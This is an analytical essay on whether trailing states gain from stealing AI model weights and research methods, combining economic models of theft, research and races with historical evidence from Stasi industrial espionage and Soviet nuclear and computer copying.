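Stolen technology does not always add to what the thief has. A state that steals the weights of a strong model has little further use for a weaker model that it trained itself. Suppose the stolen technology is worth L in total and the state simply uses whichever is better. If L is greater than anything it could develop alone, its expected result is

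[kt/(kt + D)] × L + [D/(kt + D)] × b(R − t)

Its own research now counts only when the theft fails. Working out whether one more unit of theft raises this total gives a condition in which t cancels out:

k(L − bR) > bD

If this condition holds, every additional unit of theft is worthwhile, so the state should put everything into theft. Otherwise it should steal nothing. With L = 100, D = 10 and k = b = 1, the threshold is a budget of 90. A state with a budget of 89 would spend it all on theft, while a state with 91 would spend it all on research, even though it is still 9 behind.

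A state with 50 units of resources illustrates why there is no stopping point between all research and all theft. Moving the first unit into theft adds about ten percentage points to the chance of rising from 50 to 100, an expected gain of about 5 for one unit of research given up. Once the state has put 40 units into theft, another unit adds only about 0.4 points. But the state's own research is down to 10, so success would now improve its position by 90, and the expected gain is 0.36. The research given up matters only in the 20% of cases where the theft fails, so the expected loss is 0.2. Both the gain and the loss shrink as the state shifts more into theft, but the gain stays larger throughout. With everything in theft, the state expects 83.3 instead of 50, but has a one-in-six chance of ending with nothing.

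In Hirshleifer's model, the shift from producing to taking is gradual, because each side always gets a share of its own research and can trade a little less producing for a little more taking. But when stolen technology replaces the thief's own, a successful theft makes the thief's research worthless, so a state that expects to succeed has less reason to do any.

Real governments are unlikely to behave this abruptly. A government that disliked risk would probably keep some research going as insurance, and one that needed its own researchers to run what it stole would probably keep some going too. Diminishing returns would also make the first few research projects too valuable to abandon. Still, the calculation suggests that a trailing state's interest in stealing finished models could fall quite suddenly as its own models improved, well before it caught up.

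### When stolen methods improve the thief's research

Algorithmic secrets are different again, because their main use is to make a laboratory's own work more productive. Suppose that a successful theft doubles the output of the state's research. Its expected result is then

b(R − t) × (1 + kt/(kt + D))

The more research a state does, the more it gains from doubling that research. The following table compares the best theft effort for the three uses of stolen technology, again with D = 10 and k = b = 1, and with G = L = 100. Effort shares are in brackets.

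| Trailing state's budget | Adds to its own work | Replaces its own work | Doubles the output of its research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.6 (22%) | 0 | 13.5 (13%) |
| 50 | 21.6 (43%) | 50 (100%) | 7.3 (15%) |
| 20 | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 2.2 (11%) |
| 10 | 10 (100%) | 10 (100%) | 0 |

The paradox of power does not hold in the last column. The share of its budget that a state spends on theft barely changes between budgets of 100 and 50, then falls. The poorest state does not steal at all because it has too little research for a stolen method to improve, though it would spend its whole budget on stealing a finished product.

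This suggests that a very poor state would mostly want weights, and that states that already have large research programmes have the most to gain from algorithmic secrets. A state close behind the leader may therefore be the more serious threat to a laboratory's methods, even if a poorer state is more desperate to catch up.

### How the threat of spying changes what there is to steal

All three versions take the leader's technology as fixed. If the leader expects its secrets to be stolen, it may develop less technology, leaving less to steal.

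Chen and colleagues built a model around this. Innovation has two stages, a breakthrough that no patent can protect and a finished product that one can. Only the leading firm is able to make the breakthrough. A less innovative rival can develop the product if it learns how, so it makes a single investment at the start to infiltrate the leader, who cannot detect it. The leader doesn't know whether the breakthrough is possible. The longer it works without success, the more pessimistic it becomes, and it gives up once the chance that the idea is feasible falls below

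(research cost per expected breakthrough) / (expected value of a breakthrough)

Here the research cost is what the leader would expect to spend if the idea were feasible. Suppose this cost is 20, and a breakthrough is worth 100 to a leader who develops it alone but only 50 if a spy is racing to finish the same product. A leader who is sure that nobody is spying continues the research until the odds that the idea is feasible drop below 20%. A leader who thinks there is an even chance of a spy stops at about 27%, and one who is certain there is a spy stops at 40%.

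When the leader stops earlier, it makes fewer breakthroughs, which lowers the return on spying. Chen and colleagues show that the two sides settle at a single point where some espionage is worthwhile but infiltration is never certain. They also find that a larger reward for the final product can reduce innovation, because it attracts so much more spying that the leader gives up sooner. The one-sided illustration, in which a higher G simply meant more theft, therefore overstates what a state could gain from a large and lasting campaign, although it may be about right for a single theft that the leader didn't expect.

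Research fell after thefts at the firms that Kao and Tadepalli studied, which also left less for a thief to steal later. Fear of another theft was probably not the reason, since the study found little sign that victims became more guarded. The firms did not cut back on patents with foreign inventors, hire fewer Chinese graduates in technical fields or leave the Chinese market. More likely, they had less revenue to spend on research or less to gain from it. Governments may respond differently, since a state that saw AI as a security matter might spend more on research after a theft to restore its lead.

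Other models reach mixed conclusions about how spying affects research as a whole. In *Inventing or Spying?* (Cozzi, 2001), researchers divide their time between developing their own ideas and searching for other people's, and the relative incentive to spy grows with the size of the skilled population. Cozzi and Spinesi observe that ideas are much easier to steal than land or machinery. In their model, the fraction of labour engaged in spying tends to stay constant as the population grows, and economic growth is lower where research is more exposed to theft. Stupak's *Industrial cyberespionage in research and development races* lets competitors spy on each other throughout a race and finds that total investment can rise or fall, while the final product is sometimes better. Mutual theft is more likely to be harmless when each side has something the other lacks, but a trailing state often has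 less worth stealing.

The effect of theft on innovation also depends on who steals. Chen and colleagues find that the leader innovates more when the spy is an independent hacker who can sell the secret to only one buyer, because the leader can then pay to keep it from leaking. This result requires that the hacker can commit to a single sale. Such a promise is hard to believe when the secret is non-rival, since a hacker who has sold the leader its own model weights can keep a copy and sell them again.

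Finally, a thief may get only one look. When Chen and colleagues let the rival see the leader's work only once, at a time the rival chooses, it picks an unpredictable moment within a window. If it looks too early, there is probably nothing to steal, and if it waits too long, the leader has already reached the market. The leader slows its research while the window is open. A trailing state with one well-placed source in a laboratory would face much the same choice, and the faster the laboratory replaces its models, the more the state could lose by acting too soon.

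## Whether a laggard speeds up or gives up when the frontier moves

The two sides in Hirshleifer's model divide their budgets only once. States that compete over AI choose again every year, and each choice affects their position for the next one. A laggard therefore has to consider how the leader will respond after the laggard catches up. Economists who study such races often find that a side that is far behind reduces its effort. This discouragement effect is the opposite of the paradox of power.

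### Why the side ahead may try harder

In *A Theory of Rivalry*, Rasmusen (1989) asked whether a follower tries harder than a leader. In his model, two identical rivals compete over several periods for shares of a fixed prize. Each is ahead, level or behind. Effort raises a rival's chance of moving up one step and lowers the other's.

In an example with invented numbers, two sides compete over two periods. Whoever is ahead at the end gets a prize of 100, or each side gets 50 if they are level. In each period, a side's chance of gaining a step is 25%, plus ten percentage points for each unit by which the square root of its effort exceeds the square root of its rival's.

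In the last period, a laggard would gain 50 by catching up and the leader would lose 50, so each spends 6.25. If they start level, each could gain 50 or lose 50, so each spends 25. After subtracting this spending, entering the last period is worth about 81 to a state that is ahead, 25 to one that is level and 6 to one that is behind.

In the first period, the leader therefore has 56 to lose and spends 7.9, while the laggard has only 19 to gain and spends 0.9. Catching up would mostly bring the laggard into a fight that requires heavy spending, and the leader spends more now to avoid that fight.

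In the last period, the laggard spends as much as the leader, as the poorer side does in Hirshleifer's model, so a laggard with a smaller budget would spend a larger share of it. In the first period, the laggard is discouraged entirely because it looks ahead, and it spends only a ninth as much as the leader. Even with half the leader's budget, it would be spending a smaller share of its budget than the leader.

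Rasmusen thought a race for the best military technology was practically identical to his model, and predicted that the winning side would spend more. But he abandoned the paper, and according to a note in the draft, the proof for races of more than two periods is flawed. Adding a third period to the example gives the same pattern, with the leader spending 6.1 and the laggard 0.5 at the start, but one example doesn't establish a general rule. Rasmusen also describes a 1985 model by Reinganum with the opposite result, in which the incumbent does less research than its rivals because a new technology would replace revenue it already earns.

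### What decides between fighting harder and giving up

Rasmusen points out that the rivals in his model don't choose between fighting and producing, as Hirshleifer's do. A laggard in Rasmusen's race keeps whatever it doesn't spend. In Hirshleifer's model, when the poorer side moves resources out of fighting, they go into a common pool of output that its rival can seize, so holding back is worth much less. A laggard should therefore be more willing to give up a contest if it can use its resources for something its rival can't seize. For a state behind in AI, this might be research that nobody else can easily use, or a different technology.

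A laggard's choice also depends on how much second place is worth. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states competing to be the first to reach a transformative form of AI. Ordinary discoveries along the way also have value. The leader gets all of a discovery's value until the laggard makes it too, after which each state gets half in every period.

Take a laggard so far behind that it has no hope of winning. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, research costs 1 per period, plus an expected 0.25 for accidents, and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each period counts for 95% as much as the one before, so a payment in every future period is worth 19 times a single payment. If a discovery is worth v per period in total, the laggard should continue its research when

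0.4 × 19 × v/2 > 1.25

which requires v to be above about 0.33. Stafford and Trager set v at 0.9 in this example, so the laggard continues however far behind it falls. If v were 0.2, it would drop out once the gap became large enough. They call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". AI models already earn money and do useful work without any final breakthrough, which is a reason to expect laggards in AI to keep going.

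Stafford and Trager asked when the leader could persuade a laggard to stay out of the race by sharing some of its discoveries. In the same example, a laggard one discovery behind would refuse the deal because it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard were two discoveries behind, both states would accept. If it were three or more behind, the leader would refuse because the laggard would no longer be much of a threat. Paying the laggard works less well, since the leader would stop paying once it was far enough ahead. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

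Their baseline model has no theft, because knowledge moves only when the leader chooses to share it. Theft could make a laggard less willing to accept a bargain over sharing, since it could steal what the leader is offering, but it could also make a leader that knows its lead is insecure more willing to offer one.

Whether a laggard gives up also depends on the cost of staying in the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose most advanced model can cause a disaster if it gets too far ahead of safety research. In their "pacing equilibrium", the firm behind always races at full speed, while the firm ahead may pause to let safety catch up. Development has no direct cost in this model, so a laggard would save nothing by giving up. Real AI development is extremely expensive, so the result probably understates how often laggards slow down. The baseline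 model also leaves out theft and leakage.

Rasmusen's result no longer holds if a laggard can take the lead in a single jump, because the leader could then lose exactly as much as the laggard could gain. In the example above, each side would spend 6.25 in the first period and 25 in the last, whatever its position.

Stealing a finished model is the closest thing in AI to such a jump. But a thief gets at best what the leader had on the day of the theft, which can bring it nearly level but not ahead. It would then face the same costly close race that discourages the laggard in Rasmusen's model, because theft makes it easier to catch up but doesn't increase the reward for having done so.

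### Laggards that gamble

A laggard's hopes depend partly on how uncertain the race is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between racing to superintelligence and accepting a moratorium. If both states pause, the laggard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(Δ/σ))

where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability and σ measures technological uncertainty. The formula has the same shape as Hirshleifer's difference formula, with the gap in capability in place of the gap in effort. It has no term for theft. With Δ = 0.2, the laggard's chance is 27% if σ is 0.2, 12% if σ is 0.1 and about 2% if σ is 0.05. The same gap could therefore discourage a laggard in a predictable technology and leave it with real hope in an unpredictable one.

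A laggard with little hope of winning safely may take risks instead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another preliminary draft, let each state decide whether to deploy a powerful technology before it fully understands it. Doing so could win the race or cause a disaster that harms both states. Let the disaster cost 1 and let losing the race cost e, which is higher the more hostile the rivals are. If a laggard is otherwise certain to lose, and deploying early gives it a chance w of winning and a chance d of causing a disaster, the gamble is worthwhile when

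(w + d)e > d

Suppose d is 10%. A capable laggard with a 30% chance of winning would gamble against a hated rival (e = 0.6), but not against one whose victory it would tolerate (e = 0.1). A laggard with a 2% chance of winning would not gamble against either rival. Stafford and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous laggards are frustrated but capable.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, progress happens at a fixed rate, and states choose neither how hard to work on research nor whether to steal. Still, the same logic suggests that a frustrated laggard might risk retaliation when a more comfortable state would not. In their discussion, they consider what would happen if hacking became so effective that great powers could no longer keep secrets. Two hostile rivals might behave more cautiously if they ended up level. But hopeless laggards could also become capable ones, which might greatly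 increase the danger.

Laggards can also publish their work. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models developers who care only about how far they are ahead of or behind their best rival. A developer that opens its models gets help from outside contributors, but its rivals can use the models too. If opening a model would move its developer forward by 5, the developer should open it if the best rival would gain 2, but not if the rival would gain 8. A leader usually has little to learn from a distant laggard's model, so laggards gain the most from openness. The paper models only voluntary sharing. For a state in China's position, publishing open-weight models may thus be a cheaper response to being behind than a larger research budget or more spies.

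*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the theft of model weights and treats the risk as an open question, because AI could help developers prevent cyberattacks as well as help attackers carry them out.

### A stolen model against a moving frontier

None of these models shows how long the benefit of a theft lasts, but simple arithmetic gives a first answer. Suppose a state is six months behind the leader and would otherwise stay there. It steals the leader's newest AI model and has it running two months later. The leader has advanced two months in that time, so the thief is now two months behind, four months closer than before.

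Now suppose that paying for the theft slows the thief's own progress to 0.8 of the leader's pace. It falls behind by another 0.2 months every month, and the four months it gained are gone after 20 months. In general, if the original lag is L months, it takes d months to get the model running, and the thief then progresses at a fraction s of the leader's pace, the gain lasts for

(L − d)/(1 − s) months.

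| Lag before the theft | Time to get the model running | Pace afterwards | Months gained | Gain is gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 0.8 | 4 | 20 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 0.9 | 4 | 40 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 0.8 | 2 | 10 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | 0.8 | 1 | 5 months |
| 10 months | 2 months | 0.8 | 8 | 40 months |

Most estimates of China's lag fall between three and ten months, and the last two rows show how much the benefit of theft depends on where in that range the lag falls. If the lag is three months, getting the stolen model to run uses up most of the time the thief gained.

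In the first case, the thief is better off for 20 months than it would have been without stealing, and worse off after that. By month 40 it is ten months behind instead of six, and its average position since the stolen model began running is no better than if it had never stolen. A government might accept this if it expects a decisive moment within the next year, but it should not if it expects a long competition, unless it can steal again or restore its own pace. If the slowdown lasted only ten months, the thief would lose two of the four months it had gained and could then stay four months behind indefinitely.

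If the state gets a new stolen model running every 12 months, its lag varies between 2 and 4.4 months. Each theft after the first gains it only 2.4 months, because it is already down to a 4.4-month lag when the new model starts running. If an attempt fails, the state gains nothing and still suffers the slowdown.

### When technology leaks without theft

The example assumes that the laggard would keep pace with the leader by itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the frontier. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so it is fastest when the follower is far behind. The follower doesn't choose how much to spend on getting this knowledge or whether to steal it.

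In Gan's main case, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Those two figures imply that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured the share directly. In a simpler version of the model with constant speeds, the share falls from 94% to 58% as the starting lag rises from four months to eight.

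Set the leader's pace in that simpler version at one month of progress per month. The follower's own research then supplies about 0.2 months of progress per month, and diffusion closes about 13% of the gap. At six months behind, diffusion adds 0.8, so the follower exactly keeps pace. If the leader keeps moving, the gap settles at

(leader's pace − follower's own research) / fraction of the gap closed each month

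or (1 − 0.2)/0.133, which is six months.

If this follower steals a model and cuts its lag to two months, it has less left to learn from the leader, so its pace drops from 1 to about 0.47, even if the theft cost it nothing. Half of the four-month gain is gone after about five months, and less than one month of it is left after a year. This is much faster than the 20 months in the example above. A single theft gives the follower some of what it would have picked up anyway, but earlier.

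A lasting espionage campaign is different, because it can raise the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month. Suppose the campaign raises that fraction from 13% to 20% but takes half of the follower's research effort. The gap then settles at (1 − 0.1)/0.2, or 4.5 months, so the campaign narrows it. The follower loses little by diverting the effort because its own research was producing little, much like the less productive side in Hirshleifer's model. But if having fewer researchers left the follower less able to use what it collects, and the fraction fell to 10%, the gap would settle at nine months.

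Copying also stops helping a follower once it catches up with the leader. By Gan's main numbers, the follower's own research would then run at only about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. A state that relied on copying could therefore get close to the leader but have no way to pass it.

### How fast the frontier is moving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

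On that trend, a model six months behind the frontier would manage tasks of about 8.5 hours, and one two months behind, about 18 hours. The theft in the example would therefore more than double the length of tasks the thief's best model could complete. If horizons doubled only every 7.2 months, the same theft would raise that length from about 15 hours to 22. Faster progress makes each month gained worth more, but it also makes the stolen model obsolete sooner. At the current rate, the leader would have a model with twice the stolen model's horizon within four months of the theft.

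The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimated length of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doublings are also not equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

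Real work is harder for AI than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A state that steals a model should therefore expect much less from it than the benchmark suggests, although the same is true for the model's owner.

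The gains are also uneven. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Models do worse at research tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A state that stole a current model would still need people who can decide what research is worth doing.

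### When AI does more of the research

AI now also speeds up the leader's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's work on AI research.

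Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes a rival could use what it knows about speeding up research.

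Suppose that, in the same example, AI doubles the leader's pace while the trailing state's pace stays the same. The gap starts at six months, measured in progress at the old rate, and without a theft it would grow by one month every month. If the trailing state stole the leader's model and took two months to get it running, it would then be four months behind instead of two, because the leader now makes twice as much progress in that time.

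How the gap then changes depends on whether the stolen model speeds up the thief's research. If it doesn't, and the theft again slows the thief's pace to 0.8, the gap returns to six in less than two months. If the stolen model does useful research, the speedup could more than offset that slowdown. The table uses an assumed pace of 1.5 for this case, still below the leader's 2 because the thief has fewer chips.

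| | Gap two months after the theft | Gap a year after that |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 8 | 20 |
| Theft, own pace falls to 0.8 | 4 | 18.4 |
| Theft, own pace rises to 1.5 | 4 | 10 |

In the second row, the theft has little value after a year, because the thief is only 1.6 months of progress ahead of where it would have been without stealing. In the third row, the advantage from stealing has grown from four months to ten, but the thief is further behind the leader than it was before the theft.

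## What earlier states gained by stealing technology

The examples of stolen AI models used assumed numbers because governments do not publish what they gain from theft. But records from one trailing state, East Germany, became available after its regime ended. Its foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, kept a database of the technical information that its informants in the West sent home, and the database survived by luck. Meyersson and Glitz used it to estimate what East German industry gained from the theft, and published their final results in 2020.

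East Germany had few ways to get Western technology other than stealing it. Western governments began restricting exports to communist countries soon after the Second World War, and tightened the rules after Ronald Reagan became US president in 1981. Theft was therefore likely to help East Germany more than it would help a state that could buy the technology.

### What the Stasi collected

The database holds 189,725 items that informants delivered between 1968 and 1989. When an item arrived, an evaluator recorded the date, the source's code name and some keywords, then passed the material to state companies and research institutes. The companies had often asked for it and, according to Meyersson and Glitz, seem to have regularly sent the Stasi lists of the technology they wanted.

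To connect the items to industries, Meyersson and Glitz took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 sectors. An item with the keywords "electrochemistry", "crystal growing" and "microelectronics" counted once for chemicals and once for electronics. They left out an item about bucket-wheel excavators because its keywords were too rare. They matched 151,627 items, or about 80%. Roughly 100,000 of these concerned computers and electronics.

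They then compared the flow of items with total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Factories need time to use new information, so they related the items that a sector received over three years, per million euros of its output, to the change in the productivity gap between West and East Germany over the next three. The Meyersson and Glitz estimate for 1970 to 1989 is

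change in log gap = −0.052 × items − 0.564 × current log gap + other terms

The other terms are patent applications, a proxy for each country's own research, and controls for differences between sectors and years. The coefficient of −0.052 means that the gap narrowed more where spies had delivered more information. One standard deviation of the information flow, a typical amount of variation across sectors and years, was about 1.4 items per million euros. An increase of that size cut the log gap by 7.3 percentage points, which lowered the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 7%.

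### Whether the information caused the gains

A correlation like this could arise even if spying had no benefit. If the government decided to modernise the chip industry, it would probably both give the industry more money and ask the Stasi for more chip secrets. The correlation could also understate the benefit of theft, because a burst of innovation in the West would give spies more to steal and also widen the gap.

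Meyersson and Glitz tried to address this problem with two instruments, sources of variation in the information flow that should be unrelated to the government's plans for a sector at the time. The first uses only informants already active in 1970. It predicts each sector's later information from what those informants supplied in 1970 and how much the group as a whole delivered afterwards. The second uses the loss of productive informants. When someone who had averaged at least 20 items a year on a sector stopped reporting, that sector's supply fell regardless of what the planners wanted.

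One standard deviation more information narrows the log gap by about 10 percentage points with the first instrument and about 17 with the second. Both estimates are larger than the main one but much less certain. If espionage had no effect, the chance of a result as strong as the main one would be about 1%, according to a statistical test suited to a small number of sectors. The corresponding chance for each instrument's estimate is about 15%.

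The results also depend heavily on electronics. When Meyersson and Glitz leave that sector out, the estimated effect on output per worker falls by about a third, and with the first instrument it disappears. Measured over five-year periods, the effect on productivity falls from 0.034 to 0.008. The evidence that stolen information helped East German industry is fairly good, but it comes from 16 sectors in one country.

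### A gain that had to be renewed

Meyersson and Glitz estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German productivity ended at 35% of the Western level, it would have been about 30% without the spies. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the total return at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

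This may look small next to 7.3 percentage points for every standard deviation of information, since the spies delivered material for twenty years. The second number in the equation explains why the gains did not add up. A sector that was further behind tended to catch up faster anyway, closing about 56% of any additional gap within three years. The average sector received about 1.5 items per million euros, so the advantage from steady espionage settles at

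(0.052 × 1.5) / 0.564 ≈ 0.14

in the log gap, or about 13%. This rough calculation nearly matches the published figure. It has the same form as the gap that settles in Gan's model of diffusion, where a follower learns less from the leader as it gets closer.

It also implies that the advantage would have faded quickly if the spying had stopped, with about 44% left after three years and 19% after six. It would probably have faded more slowly than that, because errors in measuring the gap also look like catching up. Still, East Germany seems to have needed to keep stealing to hold its position.

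Faster growth in East Germany accounts for about four-fifths of the narrowing of the gap in output per worker, and slower growth in West Germany for the rest, although neither estimate is precise. We should expect East Germany's gain to exceed West Germany's loss, because West Germany still had the technology after East Germany copied it. The two economies also hardly competed for the same customers, so West German firms had fewer sales to lose than the American firms that Kao and Tadepalli studied.

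### Which industries gained the most

If being behind makes theft attractive, we would expect the Stasi to have stolen most for the sectors furthest behind. The published averages for each sector fit this prediction. The table shows six of the 16 sectors.

| Sector | Stolen items per million euros of output | West German output per worker as a multiple of East German |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 5.3 | 7.2 |
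| Furniture, jewellery and musical instruments | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Chemicals | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Machine building | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Food and tobacco | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Of the 16 sectors, the half with the larger gaps in output per worker received about 2.4 items per million euros of output, and the other half about 0.65. Part of this difference arises because the measure divides by output, which is small in an industry that produces little. Planners also had other reasons to want computers. But the pattern looks like the paradox of power, since more effort went into taking technology for sectors whose own production was weak.

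Meyersson and Glitz found, however, that the returns were particularly large in sectors already close to the West German frontier. A factory that nearly matches its rival can probably identify the step it is missing and has the machines to use it, while a factory far behind may need many other things first. Likewise, in the earlier illustration, stolen methods that multiply a thief's own research were worth most to a thief that already did a lot of research.

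This is a problem for the argument that a trailing state should steal more the further behind it falls. A large gap may leave more to take and less domestic research to give up, but it may also make each stolen item worth less. The finding suggests that a government choosing where to direct its spies should favour its stronger industries over its weakest. It compares industries within one country, so it does not show directly that countries close to the frontier gain more than distant ones.

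### A few valuable items

The gains came mainly from relatively few pieces of high-quality information. The material also came disproportionately from a few informants, with the top 20 of nearly 3,000 supplying more than a fifth of the database. The median informant delivered four items over a career, while the most productive, code-named Froebel, delivered 5,344 in eight years.

The value of the information was even more concentrated than its volume. In a 2024 talk at the Hoover Institution, the economist Milan Quentel described unfinished work with Glitz and another colleague on about 8,000 East German spies, political as well as economic. He recalled that the top 5% of spies supplied around 60 to 70% of the high-value information.

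Such sources also took a long time to develop. The Stasi recruited one of its best-known political spies, code-named Topas, as a student in 1967. Ten years later he reached NATO headquarters, and his information became much more valuable. In Quentel's data, spies generally delivered more and better information after they moved to a new employer. A government that doubled its spending on human spies would therefore probably see little return for several years, and might get nothing if none of the new recruits reached a useful position.

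### What happened to East German research

East German companies later applied for fewer patents in sectors that received more stolen information. Meyersson and Glitz's main estimate is that one standard deviation more information meant about 0.2 fewer applications per million euros of output, compared with an average of about 0.3 across sectors. The first instrument gives a larger fall, with strong statistical support, and the second gives the largest, though that estimate is very uncertain.

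Little of this fall can have come from the government moving its research budget to the spies, which is how research shrinks in the simplest version of the argument for stealing. The Stasi's department for science and technology had between 260 and 400 full-time staff in the late 1980s, depending on the source, and its informants mostly had ordinary salaries from Western employers. Even if the department cost many times its payroll, that would have been small compared with a return of 10 billion euros a year.

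Theft more likely used up the time of East German engineers. They had to take a stolen computer apart, find substitutes for parts the country could not make and redesign the factory around the substitutes, and while doing this they were not inventing anything. Managers who expect the Stasi to deliver a Western design also have less reason to pay for one of their own. In the extreme case, a thief drops its research altogether.

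The fall in patents may overstate the loss, though. An engineer who works out how to make a stolen chip has done difficult research but may have nothing new to patent. So although the fall shows that East Germany invented less, its engineers did not necessarily know less.

The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the whole programme a failure, according to Meyersson and Glitz, because the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs and because the country's own innovation suffered as more resources went into stealing. Another historian, Jonathan Zatlin, disputes both the Stasi's operational success and its economic relevance in *Out of Sight*. Meyersson and Glitz agree that espionage displaced open research, but their estimates suggest that the country still gained overall.

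According to an early draft by Meyersson and Glitz, Macrakis found that the Stasi credited industrial espionage with saving only about 75 million East German marks in research spending. This is a narrower measure than the 10 billion euros a year, since a stolen process can be worth far more to an industry than it would have cost to develop. But an agency has a strong incentive to make its own work look valuable, so the Stasi's low estimate is a reason to treat the larger figure with some caution.

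### Keeping up without taking the lead

East Germany's computer industry gained from stealing Western technology, but the gain was limited. By 1970, its engineers had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, one of the leading mainframes of the time. By 1973, the state company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. Without espionage, the country would probably have had fewer computers and got them later.

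East German espionage became harder with the 1-megabit memory chip. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, the optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples. Informants first delivered manufacturing information in May 1988, about a year and a half later, even though the Stasi had a branch office inside the company. They delivered a sample chip in June and further technology in September. In Macrakis's account, quoted by OODA Loop, East German espionage stalled on advanced computing, and above all on this chip.

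In the same article, Meyersson similarly concludes that espionage is "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader." The estimates are consistent with this. East Germany ran one of the most successful spy services of the Cold War and aimed it above all at electronics, yet its output per worker in that sector averaged only about a seventh of West Germany's.

It is unclear how far this applies to other countries, because East Germany had a planned economy and faced a broad trade embargo, and spying technology has changed since then. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists these limits, but suggests that stolen information may be turned into productivity in much the same way today, especially in countries with strong central governments. Central control might help a government get a stolen design to the right factory, but it might also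 leave managers with little reason to make good use of it.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union made much better use of stolen technology when it built its first atomic bomb. The study *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how spies in the American bomb programme passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods for separating uranium and plans for an enrichment plant. The material also included the design of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, which two spies supplied separately.

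The design was especially useful because the Western Allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore. The simplest type of bomb needs highly enriched uranium, which the Soviet Union could have made from its poorer ore only slowly and at great cost. The same ore was good enough for making plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needs a far more complicated design, which the spies supplied. The project's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed, and having the design from two sources reassured them that it was not American disinformation.

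The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb in August 1949. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, it could have built a bomb within a few years without spying, and the historian David Holloway put the time saved at one to two years. The study adds that even this small gain may have mattered strategically. Without it, only the United States could have made nuclear threats for another year or two.

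Some of the time saved may have come from a public source rather than from spies. In August 1945, days after the first bombs fell, the US government published the Smyth Report, its account of the project. Soviet planners used it as a general guide and a list of problems to solve, and stolen documents filled some of the gaps the Americans had deliberately left. Because the planners knew which methods had worked, they did not have to explore the others.

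Spying seems to have taken little away from Soviet research. Most of the spies acted out of political conviction, so they cost very little. Most of the work in the American project had gone into producing the nuclear material, and the Soviet Union could not avoid that work by stealing documents. It still had to find the ore, build the reactors and train thousands of engineers and workers. It also had physicists who could check what the spies sent. Theft and research therefore grew together in the Soviet Union, whereas East German patents fell.

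Copying the American bomb delayed a better Soviet design. Soviet physicists were developing a bomb of their own that was lighter and more powerful, but they didn't test it until 1951 because the government had put the copy first, knowing that the American design worked. This made sense for a state that wanted any bomb as soon as possible, but a state competing to have the best technology might have chosen differently.

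### The decision to copy IBM

The Soviet Union gave up more in computing. Soviet engineers had built capable machines of their own by the 1960s, including the BESM-6, a fast computer for scientific work designed under Sergei Lebedev. But the country had several families of computers that could not run each other's programs, and little software for any of them. In the late 1960s, the government decided, over Lebedev's opposition, to work with its allies on a common family of machines compatible with IBM's System/360.

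The main gain was access to software. Programs written for IBM machines could run on the copies, which saved years of programming, and the allied countries could share work on a single standard. But design teams that had been developing their own architectures spent years reproducing IBM's. The copies were also a generation behind from the start. IBM announced the System/360 in 1964, and it had already announced the successor when the first copies went into production in the early 1970s.

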